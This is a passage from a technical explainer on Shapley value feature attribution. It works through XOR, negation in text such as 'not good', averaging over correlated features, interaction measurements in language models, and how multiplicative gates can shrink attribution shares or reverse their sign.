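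These shares depend only on the output. With the baseline (0, 0), feature 1 got all the credit at (1, 0) because it was the only switch that was up. Averaging gives each feature 1/4 because neither switch position is more normal than the other.

Averaging also removes the jump between odd and even numbers of features in parity. With n independent fair features, v stays at 1/2 until the last feature joins and moves it to 0 or 1, so each feature gets ±1/(2n). The size of each share falls only from 1/18 with nine features to 1/20 with ten.

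*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) uses three-feature XOR to criticise pairwise interaction scores. As with the product x₁·x₂·x₃, the Shapley interaction index gives each pair half of the three features' joint effect. For XOR, that half is ±1/4, even though knowing any two of the features leaves the expected output at 1/2.

### When the switches are not fair

Let p be the probability that x₁ = 1 and q the probability that x₂ = 1, with the features still independent. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that, for independent features, averaging the outputs gives the same shares as computing them for every possible baseline and averaging those. For the explained input (1, 1), the four baselines give:

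| Baseline | Probability | Share of feature 1 | Share of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1 − p)(1 − q) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1 − p)q | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | p(1 − q) | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | pq | 0 | 0 |

The shares at (1, 1) are therefore

φ₁ = −q(1 − p) and φ₂ = −p(1 − q).

At (1, 0), feature 1 gets 1 with the baseline (0, 0), feature 2 gets 1 with the baseline (1, 1), and all the other shares are zero. This gives

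φ₁ = (1 − p)(1 − q) and φ₂ = pq.

Suppose feature 1 equals 1 with probability p = 0.9 and feature 2 equals 1 with probability q = 0.5. At (1, 1), their shares are −0.05 and −0.45, although XOR treats its features alike and both have the value 1. The coalition values are v(none) = 0.5, v(1) = 0.5, v(2) = 0.1 and v(both) = 0. Feature 1 therefore contributes 0 if it joins first and −0.1 if it joins second, while feature 2 contributes −0.4 if it joins first and −0.5 if it joins second. Feature 2's share is larger in magnitude because feature 1 is nearly always 1, so knowing feature 2 is usually enough to predict the output.

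At (1, 1), feature 1 has a solo effect of (1 − p)(1 − 2q), which is zero if feature 2 is fair. If both features vary, XOR is therefore a pure joint effect only when both are fair. As p and q approach zero, the shares approach those for the fixed baseline (0, 0).

### Symmetry of the function and symmetry of the game

The dispute over X₁ + X₂, where equal values also got unequal shares, applies to XOR too. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the unequal shares violate symmetry. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* replies that v itself is not symmetric. Here v(1) is 0.5 and v(2) is 0.1.

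The same paper argues that unequal shares make intuitive sense. The attribution explains why the output differs from its average, and a value further from its own average contributes more to that difference. This reasoning carries over from the sum to XOR. At (1, 1), the ratio of the shares is

φ₁/φ₂ = [(1 − p)/p] / [(1 − q)/q],

so the feature with the rarer value gets the larger share. The same is true at (1, 0).

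The two sides agree on the mathematics. Sundararajan and Najmi note that averaging over baselines preserves symmetry if the distribution is symmetric in the two features. When p = q, for example, both shares at (1, 1) are −p(1 − p).

Gevaert and Saeys separate axioms about games from axioms about functions, which makes the disagreement easier to state. The usual symmetry axiom is about games. Under their functional symmetry axiom, two features must get equal shares if swapping them never changes the model's output and they have the same value in the explained input. The shares of −0.05 and −0.45 satisfy the usual axiom but violate the functional one.

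Shares computed with a fixed baseline can also violate functional symmetry. Gevaert and Saeys give the example of x₁ + x₂ with the baseline (b₁, b₂). If both features have the value x, their shares are x − b₁ and x − b₂, which are equal only if the baseline values are equal. Sundararajan and Najmi's own axiom excludes such cases. If unequal shares are acceptable when the baseline values differ, they should also be acceptable when the distributions differ, so calling the XOR result a "failure" seems too harsh.

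Gevaert and Saeys treat functional axioms as descriptions of what a method guarantees, not as requirements for every method. Anyone checking whether a model treats two features alike should give both the same reference values or the same distribution.

### When the switches are correlated

If the features are not independent, there are two common ways to average over the absent ones:

- Conditional averaging uses only data points that match the explained input on the features present.
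- Marginal averaging uses all data points, but replaces the values of the features present with those from the explained input.

Suppose again that the staircase records contain (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) equally often, and never (1, 0). For the explained input (1, 1), conditional averaging with feature 1 present uses only the record (1, 1), so v(1) = 0. Marginal averaging sets x₁ to 1 in all three records, which gives (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 1), so v(1) = 1/3.

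A third method treats the features as independent by combining values from different records. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the average output can then differ from the average over the actual records. Here p = 1/3 and q = 2/3, and the average rises from 1/3 to 5/9.

| Averaging | v(none) | v(1) | v(2) | v(both) | Share of feature 1 | Share of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | −5/12 | 1/12 |
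| Marginal | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| As if independent | 5/9 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | −4/9 | −1/9 |

Feature 2's share is positive, zero or negative depending on the method, although the model, input and records are the same.

Marginal averaging also depends on the model's output at (1, 0), an input that never occurs. If we replace XOR with (1 − x₁)·x₂, the output stays the same for all three records but changes from 1 to 0 at (1, 0). The marginal shares become −1/2 and 1/6. The conditional shares don't change, because conditional averaging gives the same shares for any two models that agree on the data.

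Conditional and marginal shares always agree when features are independent, but they can also agree when features are dependent, contrary to Sarpong and Commey's statement that they coincide only under independence. Suppose both switches are fair but are in the same position 80% of the time. Both methods then give each feature −0.1 at (1, 1) and 0.4 at (1, 0), because the features are symmetric and both methods divide the same total.

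### Which average to use

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* defends marginal averaging with a causal argument. A program's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the features affect one another in the outside world. If we set one input by hand, the others keep their usual distribution, so the expected output is the marginal average. Conditional averaging instead uses the distribution of the other inputs given the value we set.

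Rozenfeld (2024) goes further in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* and calls conditional averaging fundamentally flawed. With two features, the conditional Shapley value is the average of two causal attributions, one for the case where feature 1 causes feature 2 and one for the reverse. Rozenfeld concludes that the method treats correlation as causation.

That conclusion depends on reading the shares causally. The two attributions in the average are the contributions in the two joining orders. We can also read a conditional v(S) as the best prediction of the output that someone could make knowing only the features in S, which requires no causal claim. The argument is a good reason not to use conditional shares to judge the effect of changing an input, but it doesn't rule out using them to describe what we learn about the output from each feature.

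On the other side, Sarpong and Commey cite work on risk management by Aas, Jullum and Løland, who object that marginal averaging tests the model at points far from the data. Rozenfeld's example is a person under 16 with a driving licence. Rozenfeld considers such points a practical problem that analysts can often reduce, and also describes a compromise from earlier work that uses marginal averaging to explain the model and conditional averaging to study relationships in the data.

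Conditional averaging has its own practical problem, because few data points may match the explained input. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the extreme case in which each of the input's feature values occurs only once in the data. Any single feature then identifies the data point, so the first feature to join gets all the credit. Averaged over all orders, the features get equal shares whatever the model does. They tested a linear model that predicts diabetes progression from ten features and ignores seven of them. Conditional averaging gave the ignored features non-zero shares, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten shares identical.

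Conditional averaging can create an interaction in a model that has none. Gevaert and Saeys give the example of x₁ + x₂, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation σ. An interaction appears because each feature's value changes the expected value of the other. They print it as σ, but their definitions give −σ(x₁ + x₂), which is nonzero whenever the features are correlated, except at inputs where they sum to zero.

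According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models, use marginal averaging by default. The user must still choose the data to average over. SHAP's *Explaining a simple OR function* shows how this choice changes the shares, using a model that predicts survival for anyone who is young or female. For a boy, averaging over the training data gives 0.385 to being young and −0.145 to not being female. Comparing him only with adult men, who all died, sets the baseline to (0, 0) and gives 1 to being young and 0 to not being female.

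### Importance over a whole data set

The shares so far explain a single output. To measure a feature's importance across a data set, Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, define v(S) as the variance of the output that the features in S explain:

v(S) = Var(E[f(X) | X_S]).

The value of a set of features is the variance of the best prediction from those features across the data. It is zero with no features and equals the full variance of the output with all of them.

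For XOR with independent fair features, the output's variance is 1/4. Neither feature explains any of this variance alone, but together they explain all of it, so each gets half, or 1/8. Adding a feature never reduces the explained variance, so only a null feature, one that never increases it, gets zero.

For any two features, Owen and Prieur derive the formula

φ₁/σ² = ½ [1 + (v(1) − v(2))/σ²],

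where σ² is the variance of the output. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, feature 1 still explains nothing alone, but feature 2 explains 0.16 of the total variance of 0.25. Feature 1 therefore gets 18% and feature 2 gets 82%.

Averaging the absolute values of the individual shares, a common way to summarise SHAP results, gives 0.09 and 0.41, which is the same split. The two methods agree for XOR with any p and q if the features are independent, because the average absolute share is always exactly twice the variance share. For feature 1, the variance share is

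p(1 − p)[q² + (1 − q)²].

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the feature, so a switch that rarely moves gets little credit even though moving it always changes the light. This is reasonable for explaining why the light varies from day to day, but misleading as a measure of what each switch can do.

The method also works when some combinations of features never occur. Owen and Prieur give the example of a sea turtle's weight, where one feature is being male and another is bearing eggs. In the three staircase records, each switch on its own explains a variance of 1/18, out of a total of 2/9, so each again gets half of the total.

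### Measures that miss XOR

The common practice of screening features by how well each one predicts the outcome by itself fails for fair XOR, because neither feature explains any variance alone. Removing either feature loses the full explained variance of 1/4, so the two losses add up to twice the total.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, describe the same pattern for the product of two independent normal variables, Z and W. Neither variable alone predicts the product. They add a third variable, Q, which is correlated with Z but has no effect on the product. The Shapley value can still give Q credit, because Q helps predict the product when W is known and Z is not.

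If the correlation between Z and Q is ρ and both Z and W have variance 1, working through the coalitions gives

- Z: 1/2 − ρ²/3
- W: 1/2 + ρ²/6
- Q: ρ²/6

At ρ = 0.9, the shares are 0.23, 0.635 and 0.135. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen don't consider Q's credit an error, because this kind of importance is meant to divide shared information.

They also used simulated data to compare tabular foundation models, which are pretrained to make predictions from tables of labelled examples, with models built from many decision trees. The foundation models generally recovered the true importance of variables as well as the tree models did, and often better. Their advantage was clearest in measuring how well each variable predicts the outcome alone, the measure that misses XOR.

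Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, tested several measures on 10,000 samples of XOR with fair, independent features. Some of their Shapley values don't require a trained model, because they divide a measure of statistical dependence between the features and the outcome. They used three such measures: distance correlation, a version of it that is unaffected by rescaling, and the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). They also trained XGBoost, a program that builds a series of decision trees.

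| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values for XGBoost | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| Shapley values of distance correlation | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Shapley values of rescaled distance correlation | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Shapley values of HSIC | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| XGBoost trained on one feature at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Dependence of the outcome on one feature at a time | 0 | 0 |
| XGBoost's built-in importance score | 1 | 0 |

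The sizes of the scores can't be compared between rows. Shares of a probability would be 1/4 in absolute value, so the SHAP values must be on a different scale. It is probably log-odds, the scale XGBoost classifiers use to add up their trees' outputs. If so, two shares of 3.19 correspond to a predicted probability of about 99.8%.

XGBoost's built-in score is gain, the same measure that decreased for cough when the model relied on cough more. In XOR, the first test barely improves the prediction and the second completes it, so whichever feature the tree tests second gets nearly all the credit. Fryer and colleagues note that either feature can get the larger score.

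Since neither feature shows any dependence alone, symmetry and efficiency guarantee that the two features equally split whatever dependence the measure finds for the pair. The useful result is that these measures detect the joint dependence at all. If v(S) were R², the share of variance explained by a linear regression, both features would get zero, because a linear regression on them explains none of the variation in fair XOR.

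Fryer and colleagues also show how such values can reveal an interaction that a model has missed. They generated data from

Y = X₁ + X₂ + 5X₃X₄X₅ + noise,

where X₃ averages zero and X₄ and X₅ are fair binary features, and fitted a linear model without the product. They then compared how strongly the true outcomes and the model's predictions depended on each feature. The predictions depended too much on X₃ and too little on X₄ and X₅, which have no linear effect because X₃ is as often negative as positive. When they added the product to the model, the differences were no longer significant.

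## Negation in text: an interaction that reverses a feature's sign

For XOR at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, half of the interaction exactly cancels each feature's solo effect. If half of an opposing interaction is larger than a feature's solo effect, the feature's share has the opposite sign to that effect. This can happen in text when one word negates another.

Suppose a model scores the sentiment of "not good", and a neutral placeholder stands in for any absent word. These scores are illustrative and don't come from a real model:

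| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "good" | 2 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| both | −3 |

The interaction is I = −3 − 2 + 0.5 + 0 = −4.5, and each word gets its solo effect plus half of that:

- "good": 2 − 2.25 = −0.25
- "not": −0.5 − 2.25 = −2.75

The shares add up to −3, as efficiency requires. "Good" gets a negative share, although it raises the score by 2 when it is the only word present.

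*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018), an early paper on Shapley values for text, uses a similar example from a film review: "It is not heartwarming or entertaining." The word "not" is neither positive nor negative by itself, so a method that scored each word alone would miss its effect on "heartwarming" and "entertaining."

### When a share changes sign

With two features, a feature's share s + I/2 has the opposite sign to its solo effect s if the interaction I has the opposite sign to s and is more than twice as large in magnitude. Equivalently, the feature's contribution when it joins second must have the opposite sign to its solo effect and be larger in magnitude. "Good" meets this condition because it contributes +2 if it joins first and −2.5 if it joins second.

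The reversal therefore depends on how negative the whole phrase is. If "not good" scored −2 instead of −3, "good" would get +0.25, and at −2.5 it would get zero. If "not" had no effect alone, "good" would get a negative share only if "not good" were more negative than "good" is positive. In that case, flipping the score from 2 to −2 would give "good" zero and "not" the full −2.

In a double negative, both words' shares can reverse sign. *SPEX* gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". Suppose "never" alone scores −0.5, "fails" alone scores −2, and the two together score 3. The interaction is 5.5, and each word gets half of it, so the shares are 2.25 for "never" and 0.75 for "fails".

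The sign of a word's share can also depend on the scale of the output. If the scores for "not good" are log-odds, the corresponding probabilities of positive sentiment are 0.500 with no words, 0.881 with "good", 0.378 with "not" and 0.047 with both. On the probability scale, "good" adds 0.381 if it joins first and subtracts 0.330 if it joins second, so its share is about +0.025, even though its share in log-odds is negative.

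### How to read the negative score

Sign preservation applies to "not", which lowers the score by 0.5 in one order and by 5 in the other, so its share must be negative. The contributions of "good" have different signs in the two orders, so sign preservation doesn't determine the sign of its share.

Read literally, −0.25 means that "good" lowered the score on average over the two orders. This agrees with a direct test on the phrase, since removing "good" raises the score from −3 to −0.5.

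Another reading is that "good" is a positive word and "not" reversed its effect. This describes the model more informatively, but readers can't infer it from the share, because a mildly negative word with a solo effect of −0.25 and no interactions would get the same share. An explanation can support this reading by reporting the solo effect of +2 and the interaction of −4.5 separately.

The average is still risky to interpret on its own. "Good" never contributes anything close to −0.25, so a developer would be wrong to conclude that the model had learned "good" as a slightly negative word.

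The interaction's sign also need not match the sentiment of the phrase, which makes it easy to misread. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, discuss the words "bad" and "awful", which have a positive interaction in a negative text. For example, if each word scores −2 alone and they score −3 together, the interaction is +1, because the second word lowers the score by only 1 instead of 2.

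Tsang and colleagues instead score an interacting phrase as one unit, by comparing the output when only that phrase is present with the baseline output. Both "bad awful" and "not good" get −3. They merge overlapping interacting sets so the scores of the resulting groups add up to the total difference in output. The phrase's score has the expected sign, but it doesn't show that one of the words in "not good" is positive.

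### Counting only the positive interactions

Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, argue that negative interactions make the Shapley value undervalue important features. They begin by rewriting it for any number of features d:

φᵢ = v(i) − v(none) + Σ [ |T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d! ] · Iᵢⱼ(T).

The sum runs over every other feature j and every coalition T that contains neither i nor j. Iᵢⱼ(T) is the interaction of i and j when T is present, or equivalently, the change in i's contribution when j joins T.

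The formula comes from averaging feature i's contribution over all joining orders. In any one order, that contribution is i's solo effect plus one interaction for each feature j that joins before it. The average weights each interaction by the probability that the members of T join first and j joins next. With two features, T is empty and the weight is 1/2. With more features, i's share has the opposite sign from its solo effect when the weighted sum of its interactions has that opposite sign and is larger in magnitude than the solo effect.

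The argument against negative interactions comes from convex games, in which a player's contribution never falls as the coalition grows. Chang and colleagues prove that a game is convex if and only if every interaction Iᵢⱼ(T) is zero or positive. In a convex game, the Shapley value gives every group of players at least as much as the group could earn alone, so everyone has a reason to cooperate. When some interactions are negative, the Shapley value may give a group less than that. Alone, "good" could earn 2 and "not" could earn −0.5, so no division of −3 would give each word at least what it could earn alone.

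This is a weak reason to abandon efficiency in feature attribution. Words don't decide whether to join a phrase, and efficiency here is meant to account for the model's output, not to keep players in a coalition.

The proposed rule, Aggregated Positive Interactions (API), uses the same formula but replaces every negative interaction with zero. It gives the Shapley values in convex games. In other games, no feature gets less than its Shapley value, and the credits add up to more than the Shapley values do.

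Chang and colleagues motivate the rule with a function similar to the pooling step in an image classifier:

max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈).

With all features equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros, the output is 4 + 7 = 11. Feature 8 gets a Shapley value of 2.5 and feature 4 gets 3.25. They consider this counterintuitive because feature 8 supplies the larger number. API gives 7 to feature 8 and 4 to feature 4.

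However, all the interactions in this function are zero or negative, so API gives every feature its solo effect, and the eight scores add up to 32. The Shapley ranking also makes sense, because removing feature 8 lowers the output by only 1, since other features still supply 6, while removing feature 4 lowers it by 3.

### Tests of the rule, and what it does to "not good"

Chang and colleagues tested API on image classifiers, with each image divided into 400 patches. They added patches in order of score until the predicted probabilities nearly matched those for the full image. API needed 203 patches on average, compared with 272 for KernelSHAP, 282 for Shapley values estimated from sampled orders, and 343 for Integrated Gradients. This is good evidence that API ranks patches well for reproducing a prediction, but it doesn't show whether the sizes of the scores are right.

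They replaced the exact interactions with gradient-based estimates to reduce computation. Even so, 30 sampled orders took about three minutes per image on one graphics processor. In another test, which added high-scoring patches and removed low-scoring ones, KernelSHAP sometimes did better. They suggest that errors in the gradient estimates may be the reason.

The text experiment used a BERT model that classifies film reviews, and highlighted the 20% of tokens with the highest scores. In a negative review, the estimated Shapley values highlighted only "hardly be", while API highlighted "can hardly be taken seriously on any level". In a positive one, API highlighted the whole of "i really liked this movie". The longer phrases are easier to understand, but two examples are too few to tell how often API produces them.

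For "not good", API removes the only interaction and leaves the solo effects:

| Rule and score explained | "good" | "not" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, positive sentiment | −0.25 | −2.75 | −3 |
| API, positive sentiment | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley, negative sentiment | 0.25 | 2.75 | 3 |
| API, negative sentiment | 0.25 | 2.75 | 3 |

"Good" regains its positive score, but the total is now +1.5 for a phrase that scores −3. The negation has disappeared from the explanation.

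The lower half of the table shows explanations of the same model with the sign of every score reversed, so higher numbers mean more negative sentiment. The interaction becomes +4.5, and API keeps it. Shapley values only change sign, whereas API gives "good" a positive score for both positive and negative sentiment. In a classifier with two classes, API's explanation would therefore depend on which class the analyst chose.

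The same thing happens with the staircase light when both switches are up. If the output is 1 when the light is on, API gives each switch 1 instead of the 0 that Shapley values give. If the output is 1 when the light is off, each switch has a solo effect of −1 and the interaction is +2, so API also gives each switch 0.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that API does not satisfy efficiency. It also does not satisfy additivity, because positive and negative interactions that would cancel when two value functions are added do not cancel under API. Chang and colleagues warn that dropping negative interactions could misrepresent a feature's influence when decreases in the output are meaningful, as in regression. This seems to apply to sentiment scores. API is better suited to finding features that could support a prediction than to explaining the score.

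### Measured interactions in language models

Real texts contain many possible interactions, so it matters how many a model uses. *SPEX* measures this by masking random sets of words and fitting a formula to the model's outputs. Each term depends on whether an odd or even number of words in some set are masked, which is the parity function from the XOR section. The size of the set is the term's order.

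The table gives results for a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, trained to classify film reviews. R² is the proportion of the variation in its output, across new random masks, that each method predicts:

| Words in review | Terms found by SPEX | R², SPEX | R², up to pairs | R², best single-word scores | R², SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 32–63 | 150 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
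| 256–511 | 100 | 0.76 | not run | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | not run | 0.59 | −17.31 |

For reviews of 32 to 63 words, adding pairs raises R² from 0.68 to 0.90, and adding larger sets improves it little. Most terms that SPEX finds involve fewer than five words, but its settings limit it to sets of about five, so it would probably miss much larger ones. SPEX finds fewer terms in longer reviews, but R² also falls, which suggests that it misses some of what the model does with those reviews.

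The negative results for SHAP exaggerate the advantage of interactions, as the four scores for "not good" show. Shapley values start from 0 with no words, so they predict −0.25 for "good" alone and −2.75 for "not" alone. Both are 2.25 too low, and R² is only 0.20. Keeping the same shares but starting from 1.125 raises R² to 0.60, the highest that single-word scores can reach. Shapley values have to match the output exactly for the empty and full texts, whereas R² measures fit across all masks, so it is fairer to compare interactions with the best single-word scores.

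Interactions also helped in a reading-comprehension task that requires operations such as counting and sorting. For passages of 32 to 63 words, SPEX reached an R² of 0.58 with a small Llama model, compared with 0.29 for the best single-word scores. SPEX still left much of the variation unexplained.

This takes many model calls, about 16,000 to 43,000 per review. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by training decision trees to imitate the language model, as ProxySHAP does. On four data sets of text and images, the terms taken from the trees predicted outputs about 15% to 25% better than single-feature scores did. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy.

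Butler and colleagues also found that large interactions usually come with smaller ones. When they removed one feature from an important set, the remaining set was also among the most important more than 80% of the time. This pattern helps decision trees find interactions, but it may come partly from the choice of formula. A single AND of three words, written in parity terms, has a term of equal size for every subset of the three, so the number of terms is not the number of separate joint effects. Thies and colleagues add that ProxySPEX returns the trees' interactions, which can differ from the language model's.

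Other researchers count AND and OR effects directly. *Alignment Between the Decision-Making Logic of LLMs and Human Cognition* (2024) found about 100 to 200 substantial effects per input in language models judging legal cases, or about 0.5% of those possible. Some involved words that should not matter. For example, one effect involved the word "angrily" and the date in a case the model correctly judged to be robbery.

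Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, studied how open models such as Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B predict the next token. They chose ten words from each prompt and masked every combination of them. Between 50 and 150 effects were enough to reproduce the output closely. The small number is the informative result, because a full list of effects can reproduce any function. The number depends partly on the method, which divides the output between AND and OR effects to keep the list short.

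Lou and colleagues then compared pairs of models on the same prompt and target token. They counted an effect as shared if the same words had an effect with the same sign in both models. Each pair had 2 to 22 shared effects and 58 to 78 that were not shared. The shared effects were stronger on average and involved fewer words. Among the more advanced models, shared effects accounted for about 61% to 77% of the prediction by a measure that compares net effects.

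The unshared effects largely cancelled one another, and Lou and colleagues suggest that these effects behave like noise. Cancellation alone is weak evidence for that, because negation also produces effects of opposite sign. In "not good", the solo effect of +2 and the interaction of −4.5 partly cancel, yet the meaning depends on both. The study covers only single-token predictions and does not include large or closed-source models.

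Interactions can help diagnose errors. *SPEX* examines a modified version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is moving away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, an older model, got it wrong 92.1% of the time. The strongest interactions included a harmful one among both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

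A small Llama model also did badly, but for a different reason. Many words in the final sentence, which mentions that "you haven't yet stretched", pushed the model towards the wrong answer, and "you haven't yet" had a significant interaction. Removing that sentence raised accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%, even though the sentence gives an extra reason not to pull the lever. This result is stronger evidence for the explanation than the scores alone.

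A strong interaction between "not" and a positive word doesn't prove that a model understands negation. Masking leaves the remaining words in their original order, so it can't show whether the order matters. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (2022) examines this weakness in BERT and DistilBERT, which are largely insensitive to word order in sentiment tasks. One of its test sentences is "The movie is good not gonna lie", where "not" appears next to "good" but doesn't negate it.

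## A joint effect inside a larger function: when shares shrink and when they change sign

In the "not good" example, the two words were the whole input. Most joint effects are only part of a larger formula, and the rest of the formula can change how the Shapley value divides them. If the model only adds other terms, the shares of the joint effect stay the same because Shapley values are additive.

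Multiplying a function by a positive constant also leaves the signs and ranking of the shares unchanged, because it multiplies every marginal contribution, and therefore every share, by that constant. A negative constant reverses every sign. Changing a feature's units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't affect the shares if the baseline is converted too. Sundararajan and Najmi call this property affine scale invariance.

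Multiplying by another feature is different, because that feature also takes a share.

### How a gate shrinks the shares

Suppose the model computes f = g·x₃, where g is a function of some features and x₃ is 0 or 1. Feature 3 is then a gate that switches g on or off. The gate is off in the baseline and on in the explained input.

For f, any coalition without the gate has the value 0, and any coalition with the gate has the value that its other members have in g. The dividend of a set T in g therefore becomes the dividend of T plus the gate in f. The amount stays the same, but one more feature shares it. If T has k members, each member's share falls from D(T)/k to D(T)/(k + 1), which is a reduction by the factor k/(k + 1):

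| Members of T in g | Share of each without the gate | Share of each with the gate | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | D/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | D/2 | D/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | D/3 | D/4 | 3/4 |

An AND of two features has a single dividend, which belongs to the pair. Putting the AND behind a gate reduces each feature's share from 1/2 to 1/3, which is still positive, and the gate gets the remaining 1/3.

The gate gets an equal share of each dividend in g, alongside the features involved in that dividend. If g is not zero at the baseline, the gate also gets that baseline value in full, because switching on the gate alone produces it.

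These factors apply only when the gate is off in the baseline and on in the explained input. If the gate is on in both, it is a null feature and the other shares don't change. If it is on in the baseline and off in the explained input, the two features of an AND get 1/6 each and the gate gets −1/3.

### When the sign changes

A gate halves solo effects but leaves two thirds of a pair's interaction. For two features, the share of feature 1 changes from s₁ + I/2 to

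φ₁ = s₁/2 + I/3.

If the solo effect is positive and the interaction is negative, putting the function behind a gate can therefore turn a feature's share from positive to negative. For example, let g = x₁ + x₂ − 1.8x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros. Each feature has a solo effect of 1 and the interaction is −1.8, so each share is 1 − 0.9 = +0.1. Behind a gate, each share becomes 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the gate gets 0.4. The output is 0.2 in both cases.

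This happens because the gate changes the weights of feature 1's contributions. In three of the six joining orders, feature 1 joins before the gate and contributes nothing. In one of the other three, feature 2 joins last, so feature 1 contributes its solo effect of 1. In the remaining two, feature 2 is already present, so feature 1 contributes −0.8. The contribution of 1 therefore has a weight of 1/6 and the contribution of −0.8 has a weight of 1/3, whereas without the gate each had a weight of 1/2.

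With one gate, the sign reverses when the interaction is between −2 and −1.5 times the solo effect. Lundberg and Lee used an example in this range for another purpose. They asked people to divide the credit for a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has either a fever or a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both symptoms, each solo effect is 5, the interaction is −8, and each symptom gets 1. If the score counted only for patients who had passed some other test, each symptom would get 2.5 − 8/3 = −1/6, and the test would get 7/3.

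Adding more gates widens the range of I over which the share's sign reverses. With m gates, feature 1 gets s₁/(m + 1) + I/(m + 2), so with two gates the reversal begins when I is −4/3 times the solo effect. With many gates, it begins just beyond −1 times the solo effect, and the share's sign depends almost entirely on what the feature contributes when all the others are present.

Either of two conditions guarantees that a gate won't reverse a feature's sign:

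- The feature's marginal contributions in g all have the same sign, apart from any zeros. Its contributions in f are either the same numbers or zero, so sign preservation applies.
- All the non-zero dividends that involve the feature belong to sets of the same size k. The gate then multiplies the feature's whole share by k/(k + 1).

A feature can also keep its sign when neither condition holds. In "not good", the word "good" had a solo effect of 2 and an interaction of −4.5, so its share was 2 − 2.25 = −0.25. Behind a gate, its share would be 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The share doubles in size because the positive part shrinks more than the negative part.

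### XOR behind a gate

Suppose the staircase light, which is on when exactly one of its two switches is up, also only works when a circuit breaker is on. The model is now XOR multiplied by x₃. At (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, both switches are up and the light is off.

Without the breaker, each switch gets 0. Each has a solo effect of 1, and their interaction is −2. With the breaker, each solo effect is split between two features and the interaction among three, so each switch gets 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6. The breaker gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3 = 1/3, and the three shares add up to 0.

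The breaker turns the light on if it joins second, when exactly one switch is up, and changes nothing if it joins first or last, so its share is positive. But the light is off at the explained input, and switching the breaker off would leave it off. Lowering either switch would turn the light on, which agrees with the switches' negative shares. The breaker therefore has the largest share, even though it is the only feature that makes no difference when changed alone.

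At (1, 0, 1), the second switch is at its baseline value and gets nothing. The first switch and the breaker share the output equally.

### Averaging over the gate

The effect is weaker if v averages over data, because an absent gate is then on some of the time. Suppose the switches and the breaker are independent and each is 1 half the time. At (1, 0, 1), the light is on, and the first switch makes these contributions:

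| Already present | Weight | Contribution of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 0 |
| feature 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| gate | 1/6 | 0 |
| feature 2 and gate | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Feature 1's share is the weighted sum, 1/24 + 1/6 = 5/24. Feature 2 gets the same, and the gate gets 1/3. The three shares add up to 3/4, which is the output of 1 minus the average output of 1/4. Without the gate, features 1 and 2 got 1/4 each.

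The same calculation works for any two-feature function behind a fair, independent gate. Let a be what feature 1 contributes in g when it joins first, and b what it contributes when it joins second. Both keep their full size if the gate is already present and have half their size if it is not. The weight of a is therefore ½ · 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/3, and the weight of b is ½ · 1/6 + 1/3 = 5/12:

φ₁ = a/3 + 5b/12, instead of a/2 + b/2.

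For XOR at (1, 0), a is 0 and b is 1/2, which again gives 5/24. If the gate is on with probability r, the weights are (2r + 1)/6 and (r + 2)/6. At r = 0 they match the weights for a fixed baseline with the gate off, and at r = 1 they return to 1/2 each.

Signs can still reverse, but over a narrower range. With a fair gate, a reversal requires an interaction between −2 and −1.8 times the solo effect. A feature with a solo effect of 1 and an interaction of −1.8 gets exactly zero.

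Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) use the same halving in a proof about larger gated functions in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They built these functions so that a gate irrelevant to the prediction gets the largest share.

### Changing the scale of the output

A larger function can also transform the whole output of g, as when a classifier converts log-odds to a probability. This conversion is increasing, meaning that higher log-odds always give a higher probability, but it still changed the sign of the share of "good" in "not good". Squaring, which is increasing for numbers that are not negative, gives a simpler example:

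| | v | v² |
|---|---|---|
| No features | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Both | 2.2 | 4.84 |
| Share of feature 1 | 0.1 | −1.58 |
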